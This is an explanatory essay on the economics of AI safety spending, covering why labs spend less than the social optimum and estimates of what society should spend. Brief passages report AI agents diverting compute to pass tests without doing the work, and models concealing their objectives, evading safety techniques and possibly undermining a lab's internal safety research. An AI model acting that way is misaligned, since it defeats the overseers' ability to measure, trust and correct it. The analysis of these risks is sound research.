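# Why AI developers spend less on safety than would be best for society

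## How a lab's best level of safety spending differs from society's

Safety spending is the money, staff and computing power that labs, the companies developing the most capable general-purpose AI models, use to lower the chance or size of harm from their models. Labs test models for dangerous abilities before release, train them to refuse harmful requests, watch for misuse afterwards, and pay researchers to find out why models misbehave. Safety spending also includes what a lab loses by delaying a release, such as when it holds back a finished model for another month of testing.

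The level of safety spending that is best for a lab usually differs from the level that is best for society. The private optimum is the level that maximises the lab's value to those who control it. The social optimum is the level that maximises total benefit minus total cost for everyone affected, including people who have no dealings with the lab. Economists have a standard reason to expect the private optimum to be lower, which applies to chemical plants and car makers as much as to AI.

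A lab's best level of safety spending differs from society's because of externalities, which are costs or benefits of a decision that fall on people other than the one who decides. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) illustrates this with Volkswagen's 2018 recall of more than 8,000 vehicles over a possible brake fault. A failing brake can injure the people in the car, whom Volkswagen wants to keep as customers. It can also injure a pedestrian who was never a customer, and that injury costs Volkswagen nothing unless a law or public outcry intervenes. A company internalises a cost when it has to bear it and so takes it into account. For example, a court that orders a car maker to compensate injured pedestrians makes it internalise the cost of their injuries.

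### What safety costs a lab

Safety costs a company more than the salaries of its safety team. Askell and colleagues list data collection, testing, research into social effects, products that perform less well because of their safeguards, and lucrative products that a company decides not to build. They add the time all this takes, which is expensive if the first company to market gains a lasting advantage.

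Computing power is scarce too. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, divides a lab's computing power among capability research (work that makes models more powerful), safety research and paying customers. The shares in the starting case are 50, 5 and 45 percent. To raise the safety share, a lab must serve its customers less or delay its next model.

### The two conditions

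The first dollars spent on safety usually prevent the most harm, because they pay for the cheapest and most effective precautions, and each later dollar prevents less. It makes sense to keep spending until the next dollar would prevent only one dollar of expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability.

In symbols, let s be safety spending, p(s) the probability of a catastrophe at that level of spending, and L the loss if the catastrophe happens. One more dollar lowers the probability by a small amount, which mathematicians write −p′(s). The best level of spending satisfies

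−p′(s) × L = 1.

This condition can be used for both a lab and society, but L differs between them even if they agree about how dangerous the technology is and how well the precautions work. For the lab, L is the loss to the people who control it, through damages, lost sales, or a collapse in its share price. For society, L is the loss to everyone. The lab stops spending more on safety when the last dollar saves it a dollar, though that same dollar may still be saving society as a whole five or fifty.

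If even the first dollar spent on safety would prevent less than a dollar of the loss that a lab takes into account, the lab's best level of safety spending is zero.

Economists of computer security have used this rule for more than twenty years. The Gordon–Loeb model of 2002, restated in *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025), concerns a firm that can pay to make a break-in less likely. The firm maximises the fall in its expected loss minus what it pays. For the two families of risk curve that Gordon and Loeb studied, the best investment never exceeds about 37 percent of the expected loss. According to *Measuring the performance of investments in information security startups* (2024), a later extension that includes losses to outsiders raises the best investment by at most 37 percent of the outsiders' expected loss. *The Security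 Cost of Intelligence* (2026) gives an especially simple version of the difference between firm and society, in a model of companies that deploy AI systems which attackers might breach. The firm's expected loss is p × L and society's is (1 + e) × p × L, where e is the harm to outsiders for each dollar of harm to the firm.

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) derives the same kind of condition for a whole society facing AI catastrophe. At the best level of spending, the last unit of consumption people give up today is worth as much as the extra chance of survival it buys.

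### An example with invented numbers

All the figures in this example are inventions that keep the arithmetic simple, and none is an estimate of a real risk. Suppose that the probability of an AI catastrophe in a given year is

p(s) = 2% × e^(−s/2),

where s is one lab's safety spending in billions of dollars a year and e is the mathematical constant 2.718. With no spending the probability is 2 percent, and every additional $1.4 billion or so cuts it in half. Jones uses a curve of the same shape, except that some of the risk, half of it in the main case, remains however much people spend.

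Applying the condition to this curve gives 0.01 × L × e^(−s/2) = 1, with L in billions of dollars. Solving for s gives the best level of spending:

s = 2 ln(0.01 L),

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose now that a catastrophe would cost everyone together $5 trillion. The table shows what a decision-maker would spend who counted all of that loss, a fifth of it, or a fiftieth, and what would follow for everyone.

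| Loss counted | Best spending a year | Probability of catastrophe | Expected loss to everyone | Spending plus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 trillion (society) | $7.8 billion | 0.04% | $2 billion | $9.8 billion |
| $1 trillion | $4.6 billion | 0.2% | $10 billion | $14.6 billion |
| $100 billion | nothing | 2% | $100 billion | $100 billion |

A lab that counts $1 trillion spends $4.6 billion a year on safety, which removes nine tenths of the original risk. It stops there even though another dollar would save society $5, because only $1 of that saving would go to the lab. A lab that counts $100 billion has no reason to spend anything, because its first dollar would save it exactly $1, even though that dollar would save society $50.

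The best level of spending depends on the logarithm of the loss that a lab counts, so the proportion of the loss it ignores matters more than the number of dollars. Each halving of the counted loss lowers the best level of spending by $1.4 billion, until it reaches zero. A lab that ignores four fifths of the harm can still spend more than half of what would be best for society. The damage is much worse near the bottom of the range, where the last few billion dollars of spending disappear and the probability rises back to 2 percent.

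The social optimum is also limited. At $7.8 billion a year, a 0.04 percent risk remains, and removing more of it would cost more than it saved. This curve happens to stay within Gordon and Loeb's ceiling of 37 percent of the expected loss. The best level of spending reaches that share when the counted loss is about $272 billion, and is under 8 percent when the loss is $5 trillion. A huge potential loss therefore doesn't by itself justify unlimited spending, because the right amount also depends heavily on how quickly precautions lower the risk. In the real world nobody knows that curve well, which is one reason estimates of the right total for a whole country vary so much.

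The example leaves out a lot because it assumes one lab, one size of catastrophe, one kind of precaution and fixed benefits from AI.

### Too little benefit or too high a cost

In the table, the lab spends too little on safety because it counts too little of the benefit. It could also spend too little because safety costs the lab more than it costs society. Suppose each dollar of safety spending slows the lab enough that $4 of its profit goes to a rival. That dollar then costs the lab $5 but still costs society $1, since the rival gains the $4 the lab loses. The lab's condition becomes −p′(s) × L = 5, and a lab that counts the full $5 trillion loss will spend $4.6 billion, the same as a lab that counts only a fifth of the loss but loses no profit to a rival.

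The right remedy depends on why a lab spends too little on safety. Making a lab liable for more of the harm it causes would not reduce the profit it loses to rivals, and an agreement among labs to slow down together would not make a lab take more of the damage into account.

Several separate causes make a lab count too little of the benefit:

- A company can't pay damages greater than everything it owns, and a lab that is judgment-proof in this way has no financial reason to prevent the part of a catastrophe that it could never pay for.
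- Rivals can use much safety research without paying for it, so the lab that funds the work collects only part of its value, and economists call the rest a knowledge spillover.
- Founders and venture investors often hold convex payoffs, which rise more with success than they fall with failure, and this can make a dangerous gamble attractive to them.
- A lab that needs cash soon, or a manager who expects to leave soon, has a short horizon and gives little weight to harm that would arrive years later.
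- Diversified investors, who own shares in many companies, would suffer if one lab damaged the others, but they seldom control the lab.

On the cost side, the main cause of the gap is the contest, a form of competition in which arriving earlier raises a lab's chance of winning a large prize, such as market leadership. A month of testing may therefore cost a lab far more than the testers' wages. The gap is smaller than it would otherwise be because customers and reputation already reward some safety, and some lab leaders want more than profit.

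Having paying customers doesn't necessarily lead a lab to spend as much on safety as would be best for society. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a lab that supplies a language model to competing companies, which build products on it. The lab may invest too little in safety because part of the value that safety creates goes to others, and the lab isn't fully paid for it.

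Caution can also cause a smaller loss to a lab than to society. Customers often value a service at more than its price, and a lab that delays a model has no reason to count that extra value as a loss. A social planner would count it, as Gan does when comparing ways to fund safety research by how much service customers give up under each. Delay may therefore harm the public much more than it harms the lab, which lowers the level of safety spending that is best for society.

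A lab's best level of safety spending can differ from society's even when investors fully recognise how much they would lose. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) models an economy of many small firms whose AI agents may divert computing power from useful work, for example towards passing a test without doing the job the test was meant to measure. The more computing power the agents divert in total, the more likely a common loss that destroys part of everyone's output. Investors account for their own exposure to this loss, but each is too small to affect its probability and so treats the probability as fixed. In the condition above, this means they use the correct loss but set −p′(s) to zero. With a single industry, and under certain conditions, they build too much AI capacity, and a small coordinated cut would leave people better off. A frontier lab is not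 small in this sense, but the same reasoning partly applies to it wherever the danger depends on what all labs do together.

Pinter also found the opposite result in a numerical example with two industries, software and devices, where the market invests too little in AI capacity for devices. More capacity there makes software relatively scarce and raises its price, which draws the AI agents in software back to useful work and reduces total diversion. More spending on verification doesn't reliably help either. When all firms pay for more verification of their AI agents and keep the same capacity, wages rise, useful work by the agents becomes less profitable, and the agents regain some of their incentive to divert. Moving money from capacity to verification can work better. The two conditions therefore explain why private and social optima differ and create a strong presumption about the direction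 of the difference, but particular markets can be exceptions.

### The market failure in the International AI Safety Report

The argument now appears in an official assessment, the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which lists market failures as one of four groups of obstacles to managing the risks of general-purpose AI. The other three are gaps in scientific understanding, unequal access to information, and slow, poorly coordinated institutions. More than 100 experts advised on the report, including nominees of over 30 countries and international organisations.

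Their central claim is that markets may give companies incentives that don't match the socially optimal level of risk reduction. They write that private incentives to invest in safety are weaker when harm is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to its source. Each of these lowers the L that a lab counts. If harm is diffuse, each victim may lose too little to make a lawsuit worthwhile. Delayed harm may arrive after today's managers and investors have gone, and the lab faces no consequences for harm that nobody can trace. Many possible victims are third parties. Bengio and colleagues give the example of sexual imagery made with an AI system without the consent of the person shown. The victim suffers psychological and social harm that isn't counted in the cost of developing the product.

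A lab that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors, and governments that regard AI as strategically important may face a similar choice between speed and safety. Liability law could make companies pay for some of the harm they cause, but it is unclear how well existing law will do this, because responsibility is divided among the model's developer, the application's builder, the business that deploys the application and the user.

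Bengio and colleagues put most of this cautiously. They write that companies "may not be sufficiently incentivised", and they give no figure for the shortfall. Their account is good evidence that a large and varied group of specialists finds the mechanism plausible, but it isn't enough to determine whether a lab resembles the second row of the table or the third.

### Incentives and good faith

A lab that spends less on safety than would be best for society may still spend something, and the people who run it may still care about harm. Askell and colleagues, who all worked at OpenAI when they wrote, treat companies as if they cared only about profit, but say they don't find this plausible. They call it a "worst case scenario" because they expect other motives to push mostly towards more responsible development. They believe that many AI companies would prefer a level of risk closer to the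 social optimum. They also warn that treating companies as driven only by profit can help to make them so.

The same pattern appears in computer security, with no suggestion that the companies mean harm. *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (White House Council of Economic Advisers, 2018) describes "rational underinvestment" by companies whose weak defences expose others. Gordon, Loeb and colleagues interviewed senior executives about their security budgets for *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector* (2015), and found little or no consideration of harm to outsiders. They also argued that some firms invest less than their own interest would justify, and raise their budgets only after a serious breach. A company's private optimum is therefore a benchmark, and its actual spending may be higher out of conscience or lower through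 inattention.

Labs publish some evidence of their safety effort. In September 2026, the lab Anthropic released *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which includes figures on how it divides its computing power. Safety work took about 6 percent of the computing power that Anthropic used for AI research and development between July 13 and 20, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Anthropic cautioned that this share doesn't directly measure total effort, because safety research usually needs less computing power than training a frontier model, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Readers also can't tell from such a share whether a lab spends too little, because that depends on how much risk the next dollar would remove and on who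 would bear the loss.

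## How much safety spending would be worth its cost to society

The social optimum in the invented example depended on a made-up loss and a made-up risk curve. To estimate a real one, an economist needs a value for the lives at stake, the probability of the catastrophe, and the amount of risk each dollar removes. Jones, an economist at Stanford, tried this for the United States and found that, in most of the cases examined, the country could justify spending at least 1 percent of GDP (gross domestic product, the value of everything it produces in a year) to reduce the risk that AI causes human extinction. That is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school. Jones's model is built on standard tools, but it understates the cost of safety, and correcting this changes the answer considerably.

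### What people would pay to avoid a 1 percent risk of death

US agencies use a value of about $10 million per "statistical life" to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. This value reflects how people treat small risks, not the price of any particular person's life. Economists infer it mostly from the extra wages that workers demand for dangerous jobs. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to remove a 1-in-10,000 risk of death, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

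At the same value of $10 million, Jones calculates that avoiding a 1 percent risk is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). The sum is large because it protects the remaining decades of someone's life. People would have years to pay it, and if the catastrophe would come within 10 to 20 years, Jones puts the annual cost at 5 to 10 percent of income.

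Covid-19 offers a rough comparison. The disease killed about 0.3 percent of the people it threatened, by Jones's figures, and Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of GDP as they cut back on work, travel and shopping. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large. Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that nobody showed 4 percent was the right amount. The comparison is also limited because people who stayed home in 2020 protected themselves directly, whereas someone who pays for AI safety mostly protects other people.

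The $100,000 is also what a person would pay to remove the whole risk, which no known precaution can do.

### From willingness to pay to a share of GDP

Jones models a typical person who divides income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction, which either strikes at the end of a fixed period or never does. The main case assumes the following:

- The risk is 1 percent if nobody spends anything, and spending can remove at most half of it.
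- Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of the removable part, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent.
- The country has ten years in which to spend.
- People value the rest of their own lives at 180 times what they consume in a year, and give no weight to future generations.

If the country spends z years' worth of GDP in total, the remaining risk is

0.5% + 0.5% × (1/2)^z.

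Jones finds that the best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for the decade. The table shows how changing one assumption affects the result.

| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP each year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None (main case) | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Starting risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Starting risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
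| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| Twenty years to spend | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Some weight on future generations | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Because nobody knows the true inputs, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including starting risks between zero and 2 percent. The best level of safety spending averaged 8.1 percent of GDP across the runs. It was at least 1 percent of GDP in about 65 percent of them and zero in 33 percent.

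Zero is the best answer when the risk is small or money does little to reduce it. Let W be what people would pay to remove all of the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. In the main case W is 0.6. Let ξ be the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, and T the number of years of spending. Jones's approximate condition for spending nothing is

ξ × T × W < 1.

In the main case, the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so some safety spending is worth its cost. If the starting risk is 0.1 percent, the product falls to 0.3 and the best level of spending is zero.

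### Why the model undercounts the cost

The main result fails a simple check against Jones's own inputs. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years would cost 1.58 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person. It would lower each person's risk of death by a third of a percentage point, which at $10 million per life is worth about $33,000 to them, or about a quarter of the cost.

The condition mistakenly includes T, the number of years of spending. Ten years of spending can remove more risk than one year, but it also costs ten times as much, so T should cancel out. The model measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts the cost of a decade of spending as if it were a single year's. This mismatch appears in the March 2025 version of the paper and in the slides Jones presented in August. Without T, the main case gives 0.3 instead of 3, and the best level of spending is zero.

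Jones's percentages are still useful. With ten years to spend, the correction has the same effect as making the risk ten times smaller, so each percentage is right for a risk ten times larger than the one Jones attached to it. The 15.8 percent fits a starting risk of 10 percent, and the 8.3 percent fits a risk of 5 percent. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of the existential risk was also 5 or 10 percent, depending on how the question was worded.

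Safety spending might also reduce risk much more than Jones assumes. Removing a quarter of a percentage point of risk is a poor return on a year of American GDP, which is around $30 trillion. If a tenth of that sum removed as much risk, the best level of spending in the corrected model would be about 2 percent of GDP a year, even with a starting risk of 1 percent. So "at least 1 percent of GDP" is still defensible, but only if the risk is higher or precautions are more effective than the main case assumes.

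Neither input comes from measurement. Jones's random runs draw effectiveness evenly from zero to 99 percent, which is a fair way to represent ignorance. A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, a forum post about the paper (an OOM is a factor of ten), asked what it assumed about risk reduction per dollar and thought that the risk is hard to reduce in practice.

It may be more useful to ask how much a given safety budget would have to achieve. If a life is valued at $10 million, every $1 billion has to prevent 100 expected American deaths. Spending 1 percent of GDP for ten years would cost about $8,500 per person, so it would have to lower everyone's risk of death by about 0.085 percentage points. That is less than a tenth of the whole risk if the risk is 1 percent, but 85 percent of it if the risk is only 0.1 percent, and a reduction that large is hard to believe.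 In the August slides, Jones called it "straightforward" to justify about $100 billion a year, a third of the earlier figure, which would have to lower the risk by about 0.03 points.

### A cost-benefit case for a particular package

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley ask whether a list of precautions is worth its price. They want an argument that a democratic government could act on. Some philosophers argue for preventing extinction because an enormous number of future people would otherwise never live. Shulman and Thornley reply that this argument would justify extreme sacrifices today for tiny reductions in risk, and that voters would reject such sacrifices. They therefore count only the costs and benefits that belong in an ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

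They consider nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would kill at least 5 billion people. Combining published estimates, they put an average American's risk of dying in one of these during the next decade at about 1 percent. Their package would cost less than $400 billion over ten years, and they expect it to lower the chance of such a catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives in expectation. Even when they value each life at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range, and discount the benefit by 7 percent a year for ten years, the package is worth $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to people already alive. If it lowers the risk by 0.5 points, which they think is more realistic, and the accounting is less conservative, the benefits are more than 20 times the costs.

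The 0.1 points are Shulman and Thornley's judgment. They ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds like this one, and claim that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one of every thousand. They also have a second argument for the pandemic measures, based on a historical record that doesn't exist for AI disasters. Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have come about once a century, so even a modest cut in their frequency would pay for the measures.

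Shulman and Thornley's package also includes little for AI. It allows up to $10 billion over the decade for AI safety and governance, out of about $320 billion in itemised costs, and nearly all the rest pays for defences against pandemics. Their argument therefore doesn't directly support a figure like Jones's, but it does make a modest AI budget easy to defend. On their strictest accounting, $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 65,000. Even someone who put the AI risk at only 0.1 percent a decade could accept the spending if it removed about 1.5 percent of that risk.

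A country, like a lab, can have too little incentive to spend on safety. Shulman and Thornley describe a precaution that costs $1 trillion and lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. By their cautious estimates, the United States would lose by paying for it alone, but a group of countries would gain by sharing the cost.

### What funders spend now

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a regularly updated list of grantmakers, gives funding figures that add up to about $550 million for 2025 and about $1.8 billion expected for 2026. More than half of the 2026 total comes from one foundation, Coefficient Giving. *Future-proofing*, a New York Times column reprinted by DT Next, cites an estimate of a little over $100 million for 2024. The software engineer Stephen McAleese made that estimate, also from grant records.

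The 2026 total is about 0.006 percent of American GDP, but nearly twice the $1 billion a year that Shulman and Thornley budget for AI. The size of the shortfall therefore depends heavily on whose target one uses.

The bulletin counts only grants, some of them more than once, and many of its entries are best guesses. It leaves out government programmes and labs' spending on their own safety work, which may exceed all the grants combined. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Anthropic reported that safety took 6 percent of its research computing in one week of July. If the same share applied to the whole bill, safety spending would be about $2.4 billion a year. This estimate is probably too high because the bill also covers serving customers, although it leaves out salaries. By contrast,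 Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, roughly estimated from staff numbers that the labs' investment in safety roles was tiny compared with what they put into making models more powerful.

Even a few billion dollars from each lab would leave the total far below $310 billion. But grants are an odd comparison for Jones's number. The 4 percent of GDP that Americans gave up during Covid-19 was mostly lost output, and very little of it paid for research. Slowing AI development would also mean lost output, because products and growth would arrive later, and a list of grants doesn't include that loss.

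### Whether the money could be used

It would be hard to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on safety research soon. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that only 30 to 60 people worldwide choose which AI safety projects get grants. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* warns that much of the new money might take years to spend because there are so few grantmakers. Both sources have an interest in recruiting grantmakers (Coefficient Giving is the main funder of 80,000 Hours), but the bulletin's own figures, whose total more than triples in a year, make their claim plausible.

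Philanthropy couldn't supply such sums. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports a projection by the head of Coefficient Giving that fortunes made in AI will add roughly $40 billion a year to American giving if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. That total, for all causes, is about an eighth of Jones's 1 percent.

Spending on other precautions could grow faster. A lab can move computing power from training to safety tests without waiting for a grantmaker, and a delay can cost almost any amount. If the last $100 billion went to delay, its effectiveness would depend on what people did with the extra time, because an idle month would do little to improve safety.

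### Why a national total doesn't tell one lab what to spend

Even if $310 billion a year were the right amount for the United States, dividing it among the labs would make no sense. Part of it would go to work that labs don't do, such as defences against engineered viruses. The total is also almost eight times what Anthropic would spend on computing in a year at its third-quarter rate. And the same spending may remove far more risk at a lab with the most dangerous models than at one two years behind, or none if it repeats a rival's test.

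Even a lab that knew how much safety spending was best for society would have little financial reason to spend that much. Jones calls the calculation "selfish" because it ignores future generations, but it does add up everyone's interest in their own survival. At $10 million each, the lives of 330 million Americans are worth $3,300 trillion. If 1,000 people controlled a lab and cared only about their own survival, they would count $10 billion of that, plus whatever the company was worth to them. In the August slides, Jones left open how to make labs take account of the value of other people's lives, and suggested taxing the chips that train AI models to fund safety research.

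## The safety that customers and reputation already pay for

A lab has commercial reasons to spend money on safety. If its model gives a bank's customers wrong information about their loans, the bank may move to a competitor, and other banks may hear why it left. Testing the model more carefully makes that loss less likely, so it may be profitable even for a lab that cares nothing for the public. How much safety the market pays for depends on whether buyers can tell a safe model from a dangerous one and on how much of the harm falls on them.

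### Why companies usually make safe products

Askell and colleagues start from a standard argument in the economics of product safety. If a client knows that a chatbot's mistakes will cost it $1,000 a year on average, the client will pay $1,000 a year less for that chatbot than for one that makes no mistakes. The lab therefore gains by making any fix that costs less than the harm it prevents, and society would want those same fixes made. If markets work well and everyone knows how much harm to expect, companies invest the right amount in safety.

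Reputation extends the effect to a company's other products, because a client that has had a bad experience with one may avoid the rest. Unsafe products can also bring lawsuits and stricter regulation. The sums at stake are large for a frontier lab. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so an incident that drove away 1 percent of its sales would cost it about $170 million a quarter.

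Askell and colleagues also describe when these incentives fail. Customers may not know how dangerous a product is, and a company that overrates its product will invest too little in safety even if customers would pay for more. The product may also harm people who never bought it. Finally, the incentives work only if the company expects a long relationship with its customers and regulators. A lab that hoped to get years ahead of its rivals with one new system might care little what today's customers thought of it.

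### One model provider and several competing clients

In Tsoy's model, one provider supplies a language model to several competing clients. Travel agencies, for example, might use the model to answer customers' questions, and it might give someone bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The companies act in this order:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety training for its model.
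2. Each client negotiates an access fee with the provider.
3. Each client decides how much further safety training to add for its own use.
4. The clients decide how much to produce and compete for customers.

When an accident happens, only the clients lose reputation or face penalties from regulators. The provider still has a reason to invest in safety, because clients will pay more for a safer model.

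A client's accident cost for each unit it sells is

b / (k + n^ρ)^β,

where k is the amount of safety data the client uses, n is the amount the provider uses, and b is the cost without extra training. The exponent β measures how quickly training helps. The exponent ρ lies between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data suits the client's task less well than the client's own.

Let λ be the price of a unit of the client's data, and A the profit that the client loses when its cost per unit rises by a dollar. The client adds data until its total level of safety, k + n^ρ, reaches

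(βbA / λ)^(1/(1+β)).

If the provider's training has already taken the model past that level, the client adds nothing.

Competition matters through A. A client with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can sell more, and some of those sales come from its rivals. The client counts them as a gain, but for the industry as a whole they are only a transfer. In Tsoy's equations, a client's own profit is more sensitive to its costs than the industry's total profit is, by a factor of

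(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ),

where m is the number of clients and γ, between 0 and 1, measures how similar their products are. With five clients and γ at 0.5, the factor is about 2.3. If β is 1, each client then aims for a level of safety about 50 percent higher than the one that would maximise the industry's profit.

This comparison between competing and coordinating clients doesn't mean that adding competitors always makes products safer. Each additional client reduces the others' sales, which reduces the money they would save by preventing accidents. But the provider has more reason to invest in safety when it has more clients, because one round of training improves the model for all of them.

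The provider may still invest too little. It pays for safety training before it negotiates fees, so it can't refuse to do the training unless clients pay. It then bargains with each client separately and receives only part of what that client gains from the training. The clients together might be willing to pay for more training, but they can't arrange that by negotiating separately.

Suppose the provider charges a subscription and gets half of each client's gain, and ρ is 0.5. As long as the clients still do some training of their own, the provider uses only a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. The clients make up the difference with their own training, so the finished products are just as safe but cost more to make safe. Once the clients rely entirely on the provider, any shortfall in its training makes the products less safe. Rivalry between the clients partly offsets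 this problem, since each will pay extra for an advantage over the others, so Tsoy concludes only that the provider "may" underinvest.

Tsoy's main measure of welfare adds up companies' profits and what consumers gain from their purchases, but leaves out the harm that accidents do to consumers. In very competitive markets, clients can invest more in safety than the amount that maximizes this measure, but that doesn't necessarily make their products safer than the public would want. The model covers only everyday errors, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice, and excludes catastrophes.

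### Customers in the invented example

In the invented example, a lab that counts only $100 billion of the $5 trillion cost of a catastrophe spends nothing on safety. Suppose that everyday errors would also cost its customers $10 billion a year without any safety spending, and that spending lowers this cost along the same curve as the risk of catastrophe. Suppose too that customers pay the lab an extra dollar for each dollar of harm it spares them. The first dollar of safety spending now brings the lab $6, of which $5 comes from customers, and the lab's condition becomes

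6 × e^(−s/2) = 1.

The lab spends $3.6 billion a year on safety, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 2 percent to 0.33 percent. If the lab can collect only half of what its customers gain, as in the bargaining example, it spends $2.5 billion and the probability falls only to 0.57 percent. The best level of spending for society, counting both kinds of harm, is $8.0 billion.

Customers can therefore pay for a large reduction in catastrophic risk without intending to, but only if the work that prevents everyday errors also prevents catastrophes. If it did not, the lab would spend $3.2 billion on everyday errors and leave the risk of catastrophe at 2 percent. The overlap is probably partial. An agent that ignores its instructions is a nuisance to a client today and could be much more dangerous when it is more capable. But a client has little use for research into whether a future model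 might deceive its developers.

### Safety as a selling point

Anthropic's sales pitch relies mainly on the part of safety that businesses can use. In an information sheet about safety and security, it tells them that its research teams work to keep AI "a reliable and beneficial tool for enterprises". Fortune's *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’* credits this focus with helping the company win over large businesses, many of which prefer its Claude models to OpenAI's. This is some evidence that safety attracts customers, but they may also have chosen Claude because it was good at their work, and a magazine profile can't show how much each reason mattered.

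Anthropic also presents safety to investors as part of its identity. On the cover of its prospectus, which a company must file before it first sells shares to the public, it links its legal structure to a "commitment to artificial intelligence (“AI”) safety and responsibility". Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's purpose as developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

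The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz read the prospectus as an attempt to sound like a normal company with a big mission. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), he complains that Anthropic plays down both the danger and its own willingness to pay real costs for safety, and mostly treats misaligned models as an ordinary business problem. A company that wanted to reassure investors would have reason to write this way, because safety that wins customers is easier to justify to them than safety that only costs money.

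### What buyers can and cannot see

Buyers can reward a lab only for safety they can observe. Askell and colleagues compare AI with aviation software, which passengers cannot evaluate themselves. Waiting to see which products fail exposes buyers and everyone else to the failures, and it is useless against an irreversible disaster.

Customers can discover some kinds of failure by trying a model out. A business that wants an agent to do its accounts can give it last year's books and count the mistakes. A trial catches common errors but can easily miss rare ones because, as Askell and colleagues point out, it is usually impossible to test every input an AI system might receive.

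Outsiders have a much harder time judging whether a lab could detect and contain a seriously misaligned model, one that pursues aims its developers didn't intend. Some of the danger arises inside the lab, before any customer is involved. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research, including its safety research (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Misaligned behaviour by these models could undermine that research or introduce flaws into the training of later models. A client that tries out the finished product has no practical way to check for this.

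Labs may not know how safe their models are. According to Nolan, Anthropic tells investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure alignment "may decline as a result". Labs could give buyers more information by voluntarily committing to outside scrutiny. Anthropic is willing to embed outside evaluators even if other labs don't, according to Mowshowitz, but wants its other proposals for pacing AI development to apply to the whole industry.

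Poor information affects both how much safety work a lab does and what kind. In the invented example, if customers notice only half of the everyday harm that the lab prevents, they pay for only half of it, and the lab spends $2.5 billion on safety instead of $3.6 billion. A lab that wants to please customers also has reason to move staff from work that customers can't see, such as monitoring its internal agents, to work that improves a published score. This may do some good if the score measures something important, but it still leaves fewer staff for the unseen work.

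### Harm that doesn't reach the buyer

Even a perfectly informed buyer has no financial reason to pay for the safety of strangers. Askell and colleagues give the example of software that courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. If the software is biased, it harms the defendants it misjudges rather than the court that bought it. A criminal who buys access to a model and uses it to write malware also often harms people who aren't customers. Anthropic's prospectus lists malware, phishing and attacks on infrastructure among the ways people could abuse its models.

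Some buyers want fewer safeguards, and a developer that refuses them can lose business. Anthropic refused to give the US government blanket permission to use its models for any lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump announced that federal agencies had to stop using the company's technology, and the Department of War designated it a national security risk. Anthropic is challenging the designation in court, with mixed results so far. Nolan reports that the company warns investors that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the case ends, and that customers might delay or cancel purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

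Microsoft foresaw a similar problem with facial recognition, which buyers could use to invade people's privacy or suppress political speech. A company may never earn back what it spends on safeguards against such uses if no law holds it responsible for the harm. Askell and colleagues say this is why Microsoft asked for regulation that would require companies to invest in reducing these risks.

A catastrophe would harm a lab's customers along with everyone else, so they have an interest in preventing one. But a customer that switches to a more careful lab will still suffer if the lab it left causes a catastrophe. Suppose a customer would bear a millionth of a $5 trillion loss. Cutting the probability of that loss by 0.1 percentage points is worth $5,000 to the customer and $5 billion to everyone combined, but the customer gets its $5,000 of protection even if someone else pays for it. Customers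 therefore have little reason to choose a lab because it reduces this risk, and the lab can't charge them more for doing so.

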